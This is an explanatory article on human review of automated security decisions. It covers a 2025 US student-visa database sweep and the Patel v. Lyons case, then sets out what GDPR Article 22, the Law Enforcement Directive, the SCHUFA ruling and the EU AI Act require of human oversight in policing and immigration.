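# Human review of automated decisions in surveillance, immigration control and arrest

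## Where a person can enter an automated security decision

Human review of automated decisions means that a person checks what a computer system has produced about someone, before or after an authority acts on it. Police forces use software to compare faces with photographs of wanted people. Border agencies score travellers for risk, and immigration services sort applications and search databases for people they might detain or remove. A flag is any output that singles a person out for attention, such as a database hit, a camera alert, a face match or a high risk score.

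Authorities that use automated security systems tend to assure the public that a human remains involved. Chatham House's *Meaningful human control* reports that Australian officials have said a human will make the final determination even where AI informs it, and that UK officials have given evidence that immigration procedures keep a "human in the loop". Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also avoids classifying its AI tools as high-risk by pointing to the human who reviews the output. How meaningful these assurances are depends on when that human enters the process and what they can do at that point.

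### One case from start to finish

A security decision usually has five steps. An authority collects data, software flags a person, somebody reviews the flag, the authority acts (with a stop, a refusal, a detention or an arrest), and the person may challenge the result. A sweep of foreign students' records in the United States in spring 2025 included all five steps, and a judge later went through most of them with a DHS official in open court. The software only matched database records and used no AI, which makes the steps easier to see.

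The government already held the data in two databases. SEVIS tracks foreign students and whether they still meet the conditions of their stay, and the National Crime Information Center is a national police database. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) records Andre Watson, a government official, telling Judge Ana Reyes that 10 to 20 federal employees, with contractors, had run just under 1.3 million students through the police database in two to three weeks. The search returned more than 16,000 hits.

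Staff then checked whether matching names in the two databases belonged to the same person. Discarding the false matches cut the list to about 6,400, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). A false positive is a flag on someone who is not the person, or not the risk, that the system was looking for. The staff check removed about three in five hits, and a later quality check found only 23 more mismatches, so human checking caught many cases of mistaken identity.

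Human review did far less for people whom the search had identified correctly and who posed no risk. The police database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged. Akshar Patel, a student, came up because of a 2018 arrest for reckless driving. The charge had been dismissed, and Patel said he had already told the government about it at least twice. Watson testified that his staff had gone through the hits case by case, sorting them by charge and outcome, and that "each record was scrutinized". Judge Reyes did not accept that this amounted to an individual assessment, and the broadcaster KION reported that the only individual check was the one on identity. Patel's file favours the judge's reading, because it went forward even though it contained the words "case dismissed".

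Watson sent the State Department a spreadsheet of 735 names, including Patel's, at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April. At 3:35 the next afternoon, the department replied with the students divided into those with valid visas and those without, and asked DHS to terminate the SEVIS records of those without. At 3:50 a DHS division chief ordered termination for everyone on the list. The 15 minutes between the reply and the order amount to a little over one second per person. Watson described a terminated record as a "red flag" that prompts a closer look at whether the student still complies with the visa. Reyes replied that a letter to the universities would have served the same purpose. AIP could not establish whether case-by-case review at either department had spared anyone.

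Patel sued on 11 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Patel v. Lyons*. Within a week Reyes issued an order, *Patel v. Lyons* (2025), that barred the immigration enforcement agency ICE from changing the record solely because of the old arrest. In its final ruling on 27 February 2026, the court found the termination arbitrary and unlawful, as New India Abroad's *U.S. court rebukes ICE for unlawful revocation of Indian student’s status* reported. Another judge of the same court ruled for a second student that July, in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026).

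Nobody looked at the other 1.28 million students, because the search had produced nothing on them. Any review that begins with a flag has this limit, since the reviewer never sees the people the software doesn't flag. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) describes the same limit in content moderation on social networks. Software selects suspect posts, deletes some at once and passes the rest to a person. Moderators can approve a harmless post in their queue, but they don't see the harmful posts that the software missed. Similarly, a border officer who sees only flagged travellers cannot tell whether the system flags one nationality too readily and another too rarely.

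An authority can also automate every step, with no person involved. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS, which flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never opened, charged those who did not answer and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit later found 93% of the accusations wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure the effect of human review, and the error rate was high even with it.

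Crootof and colleagues point out that humans design every automated system, even MIDAS, choose its data and frame the question it is used to answer. In the student sweep, the choice with the widest effect may have been DHS leadership's instruction to run every foreign student through a crime database, made before anyone had looked at a single name.

### Approval, supervision and review afterwards

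In its strict sense, "human in the loop" means that a human must approve the system's output before it affects anyone. An officer who compares a camera alert with the watchlist photograph before anyone approaches the passer-by is in the loop. The European Court of Justice called for this arrangement in 2017, when it examined a planned EU–Canada agreement on airline passenger data. It said that a person must individually re-examine any positive result from the automated screening before it could count against the passenger.

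A person "on the loop", such as an officer watching a row of automatic passport gates, supervises a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. Review afterwards takes place in an appeal, an audit or a court, once the decision has taken effect. Agencies do not distinguish these arrangements in their public statements, and scholars also use the terms differently. Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" for anyone involved in a particular decision, including a supervisor who could intervene and a clerk who approves everything. It therefore helps to ask an agency which arrangement it means.

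These arrangements differ in practice in what happens when the human does nothing. If a person must approve a flag before it takes effect, an unread flag harms no one directly, but a backlog builds up, and so does the pressure to approve quickly. Under supervision, an unread flag goes through. The supervisor has to stay alert for rare failures over long stretches, which people are known to do poorly. Review afterwards depends on the affected person finding out about the decision and being able to fight it. Patel's lawyer, who represented about 125 students, told the court that none of them had received notice. Still, it was the court, the last reviewer, that examined whether a dismissed traffic charge was a reason to act.

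### How software can settle a case that a person decides

Even when a person makes every final decision, software can largely determine the result by selecting which cases people investigate. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2019 to detect sham marriages. The tool sorted couples who planned to marry into red and green, and a high-risk rating led to interviews and home visits, or to a delay of up to seventy days. Officials investigated and drew the conclusions, but the rating determined which couples had officials in their bedroom checking whether they shared a bed. For those couples, much of the harm came before any final decision.

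The order and depth of scrutiny also matter. Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office ran a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, based partly on nationality. Officers then scrutinised applicants more or less closely depending on their risk level. When campaigners challenged the tool, the department answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, so no court ruled on that defence.

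The UK's scheme for EU residents after Brexit used software to send complicated applications to more senior caseworkers. The European Commission has argued that errors in such a system do little harm, because officials will pass a misdirected case to the right colleague. Palmiotto replies with a comparison to hospital triage, where a patient in urgent need who gets a green code instead of a red one may be in serious danger, whoever eventually treats them. The Commission's argument seems sound when the label concerns workload, but much weaker when the officer receives it as an opinion about the applicant.

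People can also shape a decision by setting its default, which is what happens unless somebody objects. Since 2013 ICE has used a computerised risk assessment to help decide whether to detain a person or release them until their immigration hearing. Chatham House cites researchers who found that officials had adjusted the tool's variables and weightings to fit the policy of the day, until it could in effect no longer recommend release. After that, every release required somebody to override the tool's recommendation. A drop-down menu can also set a default. The reason that somebody selected for terminating Patel's record began with "failure to maintain status", although the government's lawyer agreed that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along. The lawyer's best guess was that this was a catch-all, and the only option with a box for typing in the police database hit.

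All of this matters more because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. For example, a writer using a spell-checker may accept a "correction" to a surname that was already right, and may overlook "form" where "from" should be because it wasn't underlined. Experiments have documented the effect since at least the 1990s.

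Laws and policies usually prescribe meaningful human review as the remedy, which means review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result from the system. For example, if a bank's software blocks a customer's card abroad, the employee reviewing the decision must be able to see the transactions, question the customer and lift the block, not just read "blocked" from the screen. Chatham House adds that reviewers need information from outside the system, and that their authority to reject a result must exist in practice as well as on paper. It doubts that many asylum services can meet these conditions, because they have few resources and limited training and are exposed to political pressure. The division chief in the student case plainly had the authority, but fifteen minutes was not enough time to become acquainted with 735 people.

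### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues criticize lawmakers for putting humans into automated systems without saying why. One common error is to assume that combining a human with a machine yields the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination also brings its own failures, such as a bungled handover or a reviewer whose skills have faded. They distinguish nine roles for the human, shown here with an example of each from policing or border work.

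| Role | What the person is there to do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, allow for individual circumstances, counter bias | An officer notices that the matched face belongs to someone else |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A supervisor shuts down a camera that alerts on everyone |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | A caseworker explains a visa refusal |
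| Dignitary | Treat the person as more than a data record | An officer hears a traveller out before refusing entry |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A named official signs the detention order |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | A form carries a box for a reviewer's initials |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No arrest goes ahead until a second officer has looked |
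| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Staff keep their posts beside automatic gates |
| Interface | Link the system to the people who use it | An operator explains an alert to officers on the street |

The case for requiring a human rests mostly on four of these aims. Error correction has the best evidence, from Michigan and from the thousands of false matches that DHS staff threw out. Allowing for individual circumstances is a separate task, because a flag can be accurate and still not justify action, as in Patel's case. Some argue from dignity that letting a machine make a significant decision about a person reduces that person to an object, so a human's presence is itself a form of respect. A more modest argument from dignity is that the human matters for what they do, such as listening. This is easier to defend, because an official who signs a decision without reading it is present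 but shows no respect.

It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible if they had the power, information and time to decide otherwise. A reviewer without these is what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame that belongs to whoever designed or bought the system. Even when many people are involved in a decision, there may be no one to answer for it. The government's lawyer could not tell Reyes who had picked the reason on Patel's record, and thought it might have been a contractor or a junior employee.

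Human review also causes delay and costs money. Clyde argues that an agency with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need the software. That overstates the problem for database searches, where a small team can examine 16,000 hits but could never examine 1.3 million students by hand. The argument is stronger where a system produces a decision on everybody. Delay is also sometimes the purpose of review, as the friction role recognises. Objections about the reviewers themselves are harder to answer. Two officers may treat the same facts differently, so that the outcome depends on who is on duty. Officers may also be prejudiced, and research that Crootof and colleagues cite has found people following or departing from algorithmic advice in biased ways. A reviewer with wide discretion might excuse one traveller's high score and act on another's.

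### Setting up a review, or judging one

The first step is to find the rule that applies. In EU data protection law, much depends on whether a decision is solely automated, meaning that it has legal or similarly serious effects and no human took a meaningful part in it. Crootof and colleagues, following the scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, warn that this test applies to the final step and can miss earlier automated sorting.

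The kind of flag determines what a reviewer has to examine and how quickly. A date of birth or passport number can settle a name match, but no single document can confirm or refute a risk score, so the reviewer needs to know what went into it. Reviewers have to check a camera alert quickly because the person is walking away, whereas a match against a stored photograph can usually wait until an officer has looked for other evidence. An authority therefore has to set how long each review should take and hire enough people to make that possible.

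Reviewers also need testing, because a low override rate can result from an excellent system or from reviewers who approve everything. To tell which, someone has to give reviewers cases with known answers, including some wrong flags, and count how many of the wrong flags they catch.

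## Establishing whether EU data protection law requires a human decision

EU data protection law restricts decisions about people that software makes on its own. The idea dates back at least to a French law of 6 January 1978. That law barred courts from basing a ruling about someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and the EU generalised the rule in 1995 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The rule now appears in two laws from 2016. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public administration, while Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive covers the police and other authorities that deal with crime.

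Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires a human to make every decision. An authority has to establish which law applies, whether the decision has serious enough effects, whether software made it alone, and whether an exception allows that. The restriction on automated decisions does not apply if the effects are minor or a human took a meaningful part. If an exception applies, software may decide first, but a human usually has to be available to intervene afterwards. The EU AI Act separately imposes duties on human oversight, most of which the EU has postponed.

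### Which law applies

Which of the two laws applies depends on the authority's purpose. The GDPR covers most visa and border administration, such as deciding on a residence permit or checking that a traveller meets the conditions of entry. The Directive covers competent authorities when they prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes, carry out criminal penalties or guard against threats to public security.

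An officer can move from work covered by the GDPR to work covered by the Directive within minutes. A border guard who asks for a return ticket and proof of funds is applying immigration rules, so the GDPR applies. If the passport number then matches an arrest warrant, the Directive covers what follows. The GDPR also applies when a police force screens its own job applicants, because it is acting as an employer.

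It is harder to tell whether the Directive covers immigration enforcement. Removing someone from the country is usually an administrative matter, but some member states also treat irregular entry as a crime. An authority might then argue that its work falls under the Directive, which gives people weaker rights. The answer depends on the purpose of the particular operation and the national law behind it. The database alone doesn't determine the answer, because the same fingerprint records can be used in an asylum claim and a murder inquiry.

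Neither law covers national security, which EU treaties leave to the member states. The Court of Justice reads this exclusion narrowly. In a 2021 case about penalty points for Latvian drivers, it limited the exclusion to activities that protect essential state functions and the fundamental interests of society. A police force therefore cannot avoid the Directive by calling a burglary watchlist a national security matter. An intelligence service's watchlist may well be outside both laws, in which case a person on it has to rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

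The GDPR binds authorities directly, but the Directive takes effect through national law, so a police force has to check its own country's statute, which may be stricter. EU agencies such as the border agency Frontex follow a separate regulation. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of amendments to these laws, notes that provisions based on the same principles as the GDPR should have the same meaning. EU laws on airline passenger data and travel authorisation add their own requirements for human review.

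### Whether the effects are serious enough

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status. Refusing a visa, turning a traveller back and ordering detention all qualify. In its 2017 guidelines on Article 22, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities that later became the European Data Protection Board, lists refusal of admission to a country as an example.

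Article 22 also covers effects that are "similarly significant", which is harder to define. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how far a decision alters a person's circumstances or choices, how long the impact lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. An extra minute at the passport desk would not normally meet that standard, but a night in a holding room probably would, and the delay that couples faced under the Home Office's sham marriage tool might. The threshold between these cases is unsettled.

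A temporary measure can be enough for EU data protection law to require a human decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of nearly €825 million on the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and closed some permanently when the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. If the decision stands, an immigration service that automatically suspends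 work permits on suspicion of fraud would have trouble arguing that a suspension is too temporary to require a human decision.

The Directive covers only adverse legal effects, a narrower range than the GDPR covers. If software grants simple visa applications by itself, Article 22 of the GDPR applies on its wording, because granting a visa has a legal effect even though it favours the applicant. If police software automatically removes someone from a list of suspects, Article 11 of the Directive doesn't cover the decision, because the result is favourable. The Directive also covers decisions that "significantly affect" a person, so a police force can't avoid it just by showing that a flag left the person's formal rights unchanged.

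### Whether software decided alone

Both articles apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under the Working Party's guidelines, a single human click is not enough to take a decision outside them. For human review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output without any real influence on the outcome, the decision remains solely automated. The guidelines also state that an organisation should record in its data protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

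Suppose, for example, that a visa officer's screen shows the word "refuse", a reason code and a button to confirm. The officer can confirm the recommendation without further steps, but overriding it requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature. The officer formally has the authority to override, but if the screen leaves out the applicant's bank statements and letter of invitation, the officer cannot consider all the relevant data and the review fails the guidelines. Adding the full file would fix that defect, but a court could still reasonably treat the extra work of overriding as evidence that overrides are possible mainly in theory.

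The guidelines are not binding law, and the Working Party wrote them about the GDPR. They are still influential because the European Data Protection Board endorsed them in 2018 and regulators use them. The Directive contains the same phrase about solely automated processing, so there is little reason to expect a lower standard for police reviewers.

### When a score counts as the decision

When a process has several steps, it is also difficult to identify the step at which the decision takes place. The Court of Justice addressed this on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, the company disclosed the score and the outline of its method but withheld the weighting of the factors. It argued that it only supplied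 information and that its customers took the decisions, much as the Home Office argued about visa streaming.

The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation. The calculation had serious effects because, on the German court's findings, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

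The Court was also worried that protection would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation of its scoring, and the lender generally could not give one because it did not know how the scoring worked. The Court also confirmed the Working Party's view that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation has to comply with it even if nobody objects.

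### Applying *SCHUFA* to a police or border score

A border agency might use software that scores travellers from 0 to 100. If officers refuse entry to 96 of every 100 people who score above 80, usually without looking for other evidence, then on the reasoning in *SCHUFA* the score is the decision, even though an officer signs the refusal. If officers instead interview everyone above 80 and refuse 30 of every 100 for reasons that come out in the interview, the officers are deciding who gets in, and the software is selecting people for interview. The agency would still have to consider whether being selected is itself a significant effect, which depends on what the interview involves and how long people wait for it.

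Extending *SCHUFA* from credit to security is plausible but uncertain. The ruling interpreted the GDPR, so it applies most directly to immigration administration. Article 11 of the Directive has a similar purpose and wording, but the ruling does not interpret it.

The number of organisations involved may also matter. The gap in protection arose because SCHUFA produced the score and a separate lender used it. A police force that scores people and then acts on the score holds all the information itself, so the argument about a gap in protection is weaker, though the broad meaning of "decision" still supports treating the score as one. The parallel with SCHUFA is closer when the force buys scores from a company, or acts on a flag from another country without knowing what produced it.

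The Court did not say how often a user must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. Any percentage would be a poor legal threshold, since officers may also agree with a score because it is usually right. It makes more sense to consider what information officers had and whether they would have reached the same result without the score. If an authority's officers rarely depart from a score and cannot show independent reasons for agreeing with it, the authority would be prudent to treat the score as the decision.

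### Exceptions and safeguards

Under the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Visa and border authorities can usually rely only on an authorising law. They normally have no contract with the person, and consent must be freely given, which is hard to show when refusing means being unable to travel. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police can rely only on an authorising law.

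| | GDPR, Article 22 | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects covered | Any legal effect, or a similarly significant one | An adverse legal effect, or a significant one |
| Exceptions | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Authorising law |
| Minimum safeguards | For contract and consent: human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a right to contest. For an authorising law: "suitable measures" | An authorising law must provide at least a right to human intervention |
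| Sensitive data, such as ethnicity or biometric identification | Only with explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Only with suitable safeguards; discriminatory profiling on this basis is banned |

An authorising law must both allow the automated decision and protect the people subject to it. A statute that only empowers an agency to "use information systems" probably does neither. In *SCHUFA* the Court added that such a law must respect the GDPR's general principles, so a legislature cannot simply remove the protection.

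As the table shows, the GDPR's list of minimum safeguards applies only to the contract and consent exceptions, which border agencies hardly ever use. Where a law authorises the decision, the legislature has to choose "suitable measures". Measures that left out a human or any means of challenge would be hard to call suitable, but the authority has to check the specific statute for the details. For the police, the binding minimum is human intervention. The Directive's preamble also mentions a chance to give one's view, an explanation and a right to challenge, but Article 11 does not include these.

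Rerunning the same software does not count as human intervention. Under the Working Party's guidelines, the reviewer should reassess the case, including anything the affected person adds. For example, if a system refuses a residence permit because it finds no record of employment, the applicant could send in payslips and the reviewer would have to weigh them. The right to contest a decision goes further than a right to comment, because the authority has to deal with the challenge. Ordinary appeals under immigration or criminal law remain available alongside these rights.

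Biometric data used to identify someone are sensitive data under both laws, so the last row of the table applies to an automated decision based on a face match. Nationality is not on the list of sensitive data, but a score that relies on it may in practice sort people by ethnic origin.

### What an explanation must contain

People can only contest a decision if they know roughly how the software reached it. The GDPR therefore entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22. The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check found the customer not creditworthy enough.

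The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to produce that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough, since few people could use either to find a mistake. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

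For a visa applicant, this might mean learning that the system counted two earlier overstays, and that without them the score would have been below the refusal threshold. An applicant who had overstayed only once could then point out the error. An applicant told only that "the system considers travel history, among other factors" could not check for such an error.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exempt all trade secrets from disclosure. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

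### How secrecy narrows these rights in policing

Explaining exactly why a system flagged someone can also help smugglers avoid being flagged. The GDPR allows legislatures to restrict the rights to information, access and human intervention for purposes such as public security and fighting crime. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and must leave the essence of the right intact.

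The Directive gives people a weaker right of access than the GDPR. It covers the data that the police hold and where they came from, but does not include the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned that GDPR right, so a suspect cannot simply rely on the judgment against a police force. National law can also limit access to prevent harm to investigations or public security, and can exempt whole categories of police records. Sometimes the police need not confirm that they hold any data about the person.

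In these cases the person can ask the data protection authority to check the file instead. The authority may reply only that it has made the necessary checks. In a Belgian case in November 2023, C-333/22, the Court of Justice held that the person must be able to challenge that outcome in court. Someone outside the police can therefore examine the file, but the person still does not learn the reason for the flag. The procedure also helps only people who suspect that a file exists, and a person the police stop repeatedly because of a secret score may assume it is bad luck. Rights used after a decision are therefore less dependable in policing than in visa administration, so the review before officers act matters more.

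### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included a new Article 22. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission's version would instead allow organisations to take such decisions only in the three situations that are now exceptions. It would also let them rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision.

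The Commission's main argument is legal certainty. A person can nearly always assess a loan application, so if "necessary" means that only software could do the job, the contract exception covers almost nothing. Under the Commission's reasoning, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces, a company should still choose the least intrusive automated method when several would work equally well. The Commission also maintains that the package as a whole keeps the existing level of protection.

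EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, argues in *The Digital Omnibus* that one of the GDPR's main safeguards is being weakened. The new opening wording matters less than it might seem, since "may only" still prohibits everything outside the list. Critics have a stronger case against the contract exception. If the fact that a human could decide no longer counts against automation, a company has less need to show why software should decide alone.

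The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has changed its position on Article 22 during the talks. Its first compromise, in February 2026, dropped the proposed rewrite of the article. EDRi welcomed that draft in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), while the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplification in general. By May an amendment had returned in a different form. The May draft and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 22 June, both describe Article 22 as a right again. They also keep the Commission's point that a contract can justify an automated decision even if a human could have taken it.

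The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position is the source for the Council's exact wording on Article 22, since the June text was still a draft. White explained the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has settled its own position. National leaders had asked in March for a deal by the end of 2026.

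The proposed changes matter much more to companies than to border agencies, because both the Commission's version and the June draft keep the exception for authorising laws, on which public authorities depend. The package also does not rewrite Article 11 of the Directive. The Council of the EU's May draft leaves changes to the police rules until after the GDPR amendments have passed. Until then, authorities have to apply both articles as they stand.

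## Applying the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight

Data protection law governs how authorities use people's data and make decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also governs the software. For certain systems, it requires the developer, which it calls the provider, to build the system so that people can supervise it, and the user, which it calls the deployer, to appoint people who are able to supervise it. A company that sells face recognition software is a provider, the police force that buys it is a deployer, and a force that builds its own system is both.

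The Act covers only AI, which it defines broadly as software that infers from its input how to produce an output. It probably would not cover a search for the same name and date of birth in two databases, as in the American student sweep. Most of the duties on human oversight do not apply until December 2027, but several bans already apply.

### Which category a system belongs to

The Act does not apply to AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service lends its face search tool to detectives looking for a burglar, the tool is no longer used exclusively for those purposes, so the Act covers the detectives' use of it.

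Article 5 prohibits some uses of AI outright, including predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means using software to judge or predict something about a person from their personal data. The Act's preamble gives nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of the characteristics involved. Solarczyk Krausová's *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice* gives the example of a station camera that labels travellers "high risk" because of nervous facial tics. A camera that detects a weapon in someone's hand is allowed, because an officer can check whether the weapon is there.

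The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. Detectives who have a witness and phone records may use software to help assess a suspect's part in a robbery, but they may not start from a list of names that software drew up from debts and addresses. An officer's signature on the list would not make this permissible, because it adds no facts.

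Article 5 also prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing persons and certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Border control points do not count as public places for this purpose, so the ban does not apply there.

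High-risk systems are legal but subject to the Act's strictest duties. Annex III lists the uses that qualify. In biometrics, it includes remote biometric identification, defined as identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. This covers retrospective searches of stored images and, where the law allows it, live recognition, but not passport gates that only check whether a traveller matches their own passport. In policing, the list covers lie detectors, tools that evaluate evidence, and assessments of the risk that someone will offend or become a victim. In migration, it covers risk assessments of travellers and software that helps officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications.

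| System | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will burgle homes from debts and address alone | Prohibited | Predicts crime solely from profiling |
| Live facial recognition in a shopping street to catch pickpockets | Prohibited | Pickpocketing is not one of the listed crimes |
| Comparing a CCTV still with custody photographs | High-risk | Remote biometric identification |
| Scoring visa applicants for the risk that they will overstay | High-risk | Assesses migration risk by profiling people |
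| Translating a visa applicant's letters | Exempt | Only prepares the file for an official |
| Counter-espionage software that only an intelligence service uses | Outside the Act | National security |

An authority cannot take an AI system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the category depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. According to Froude, the US Department of Homeland Security cites its human reviewers when it declines to classify a tool as high-risk, an argument that would fail under these guidelines.

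### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts software on the high-risk list that does little to influence decisions, provided it meets one of four conditions (European Commission, *Article 6*, online edition of the Act). The software may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting an applicant's uploads into passports and bank statements. It may improve work that a person has already finished, such as by correcting the grammar of a refusal letter. It may detect departures from earlier decision patterns, as long as it does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. Or it may carry out a preparatory task, such as translation.

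Software that profiles people is always high-risk. If an EU country copied the British visa streaming tool, which sorted applicants into three risk levels, it could hardly call the sorting preparatory. It would have a much better case for calling a tool preparatory if the tool assigned applications to caseworkers by the language of the documents.

Providers decide whether they qualify, and no authority has to agree beforehand. They must document their reasoning, register the system and show the documents to a national authority on request. Policing and migration systems are registered in a non-public part of the EU database.

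Under the European Commission's draft, modules that jointly influence a decision count as a single system, even if a provider has split one risk assessment into several harmless-looking modules to try to qualify for an exemption from the high-risk rules. If one module extracts an applicant's travel history, another compares it with those of past overstayers and a third orders the queue of files, the provider has to classify all three together.

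### What the person overseeing a system must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text lists five abilities the design must give the overseer, as appropriate and proportionate (European Commission, *Article 14*).

The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves oddly. A police officer should know, for example, that a face search works less well on dim footage, and should notice if the number of alerts doubles after a software update. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

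Interpreting the output correctly is a separate ability. A similarity score of 92 out of 100 means that the software rated the faces in two photographs as very alike, not that there is a 92% chance they belong to the same person. The actual chance also depends on how many faces the search covered and whether the person was in the database.

The overseer must be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system in a given case. There must also be a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. At automatic passport gates, this might mean that the gates close and staff direct travellers to a manned desk. Halting the system would create a new problem if the gates opened or locked someone between two doors.

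Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be designed so that people can supervise it, with measures that match the risk. Except for biometric identification, it does not require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect. This is a weaker requirement than the one Solarczyk Krausová describes, who writes that under the Act an AI system cannot be the sole or final decision-maker in a criminal investigation. A border agency could arguably comply with Article 14 by having a supervisor watch a scoring system and intervene when something looks wrong, though data protection law might still require individual review if the scores led to refusals.

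### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, such as a police force or border agency, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time, though support would be of little use to a reviewer who had only two seconds per case.

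Deployers must also make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. For a face search, they could start by checking the photographs in the police database. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, reports that in July 2021 the Dutch authorities deleted 218,000 photographs wrongly included in their database. A reviewer comparing two faces could not have known that one of the photographs should not have been there.

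If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the regulator. Deployers must also keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different rule. Six months may be too short for someone who challenges a decision in court, since Akshar Patel's case took more than ten months. An authority would be wise to keep the logs for as long as a challenge is possible.

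### Who should deal with automation bias

Only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but argue that the duty does not match the causes of that bias. Psychologists have linked it to tiredness, workload, difficult tasks, poor training, a lack of accountability and the design of the screen. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the police force controls the workload, including how many alerts one officer handles on a night shift.

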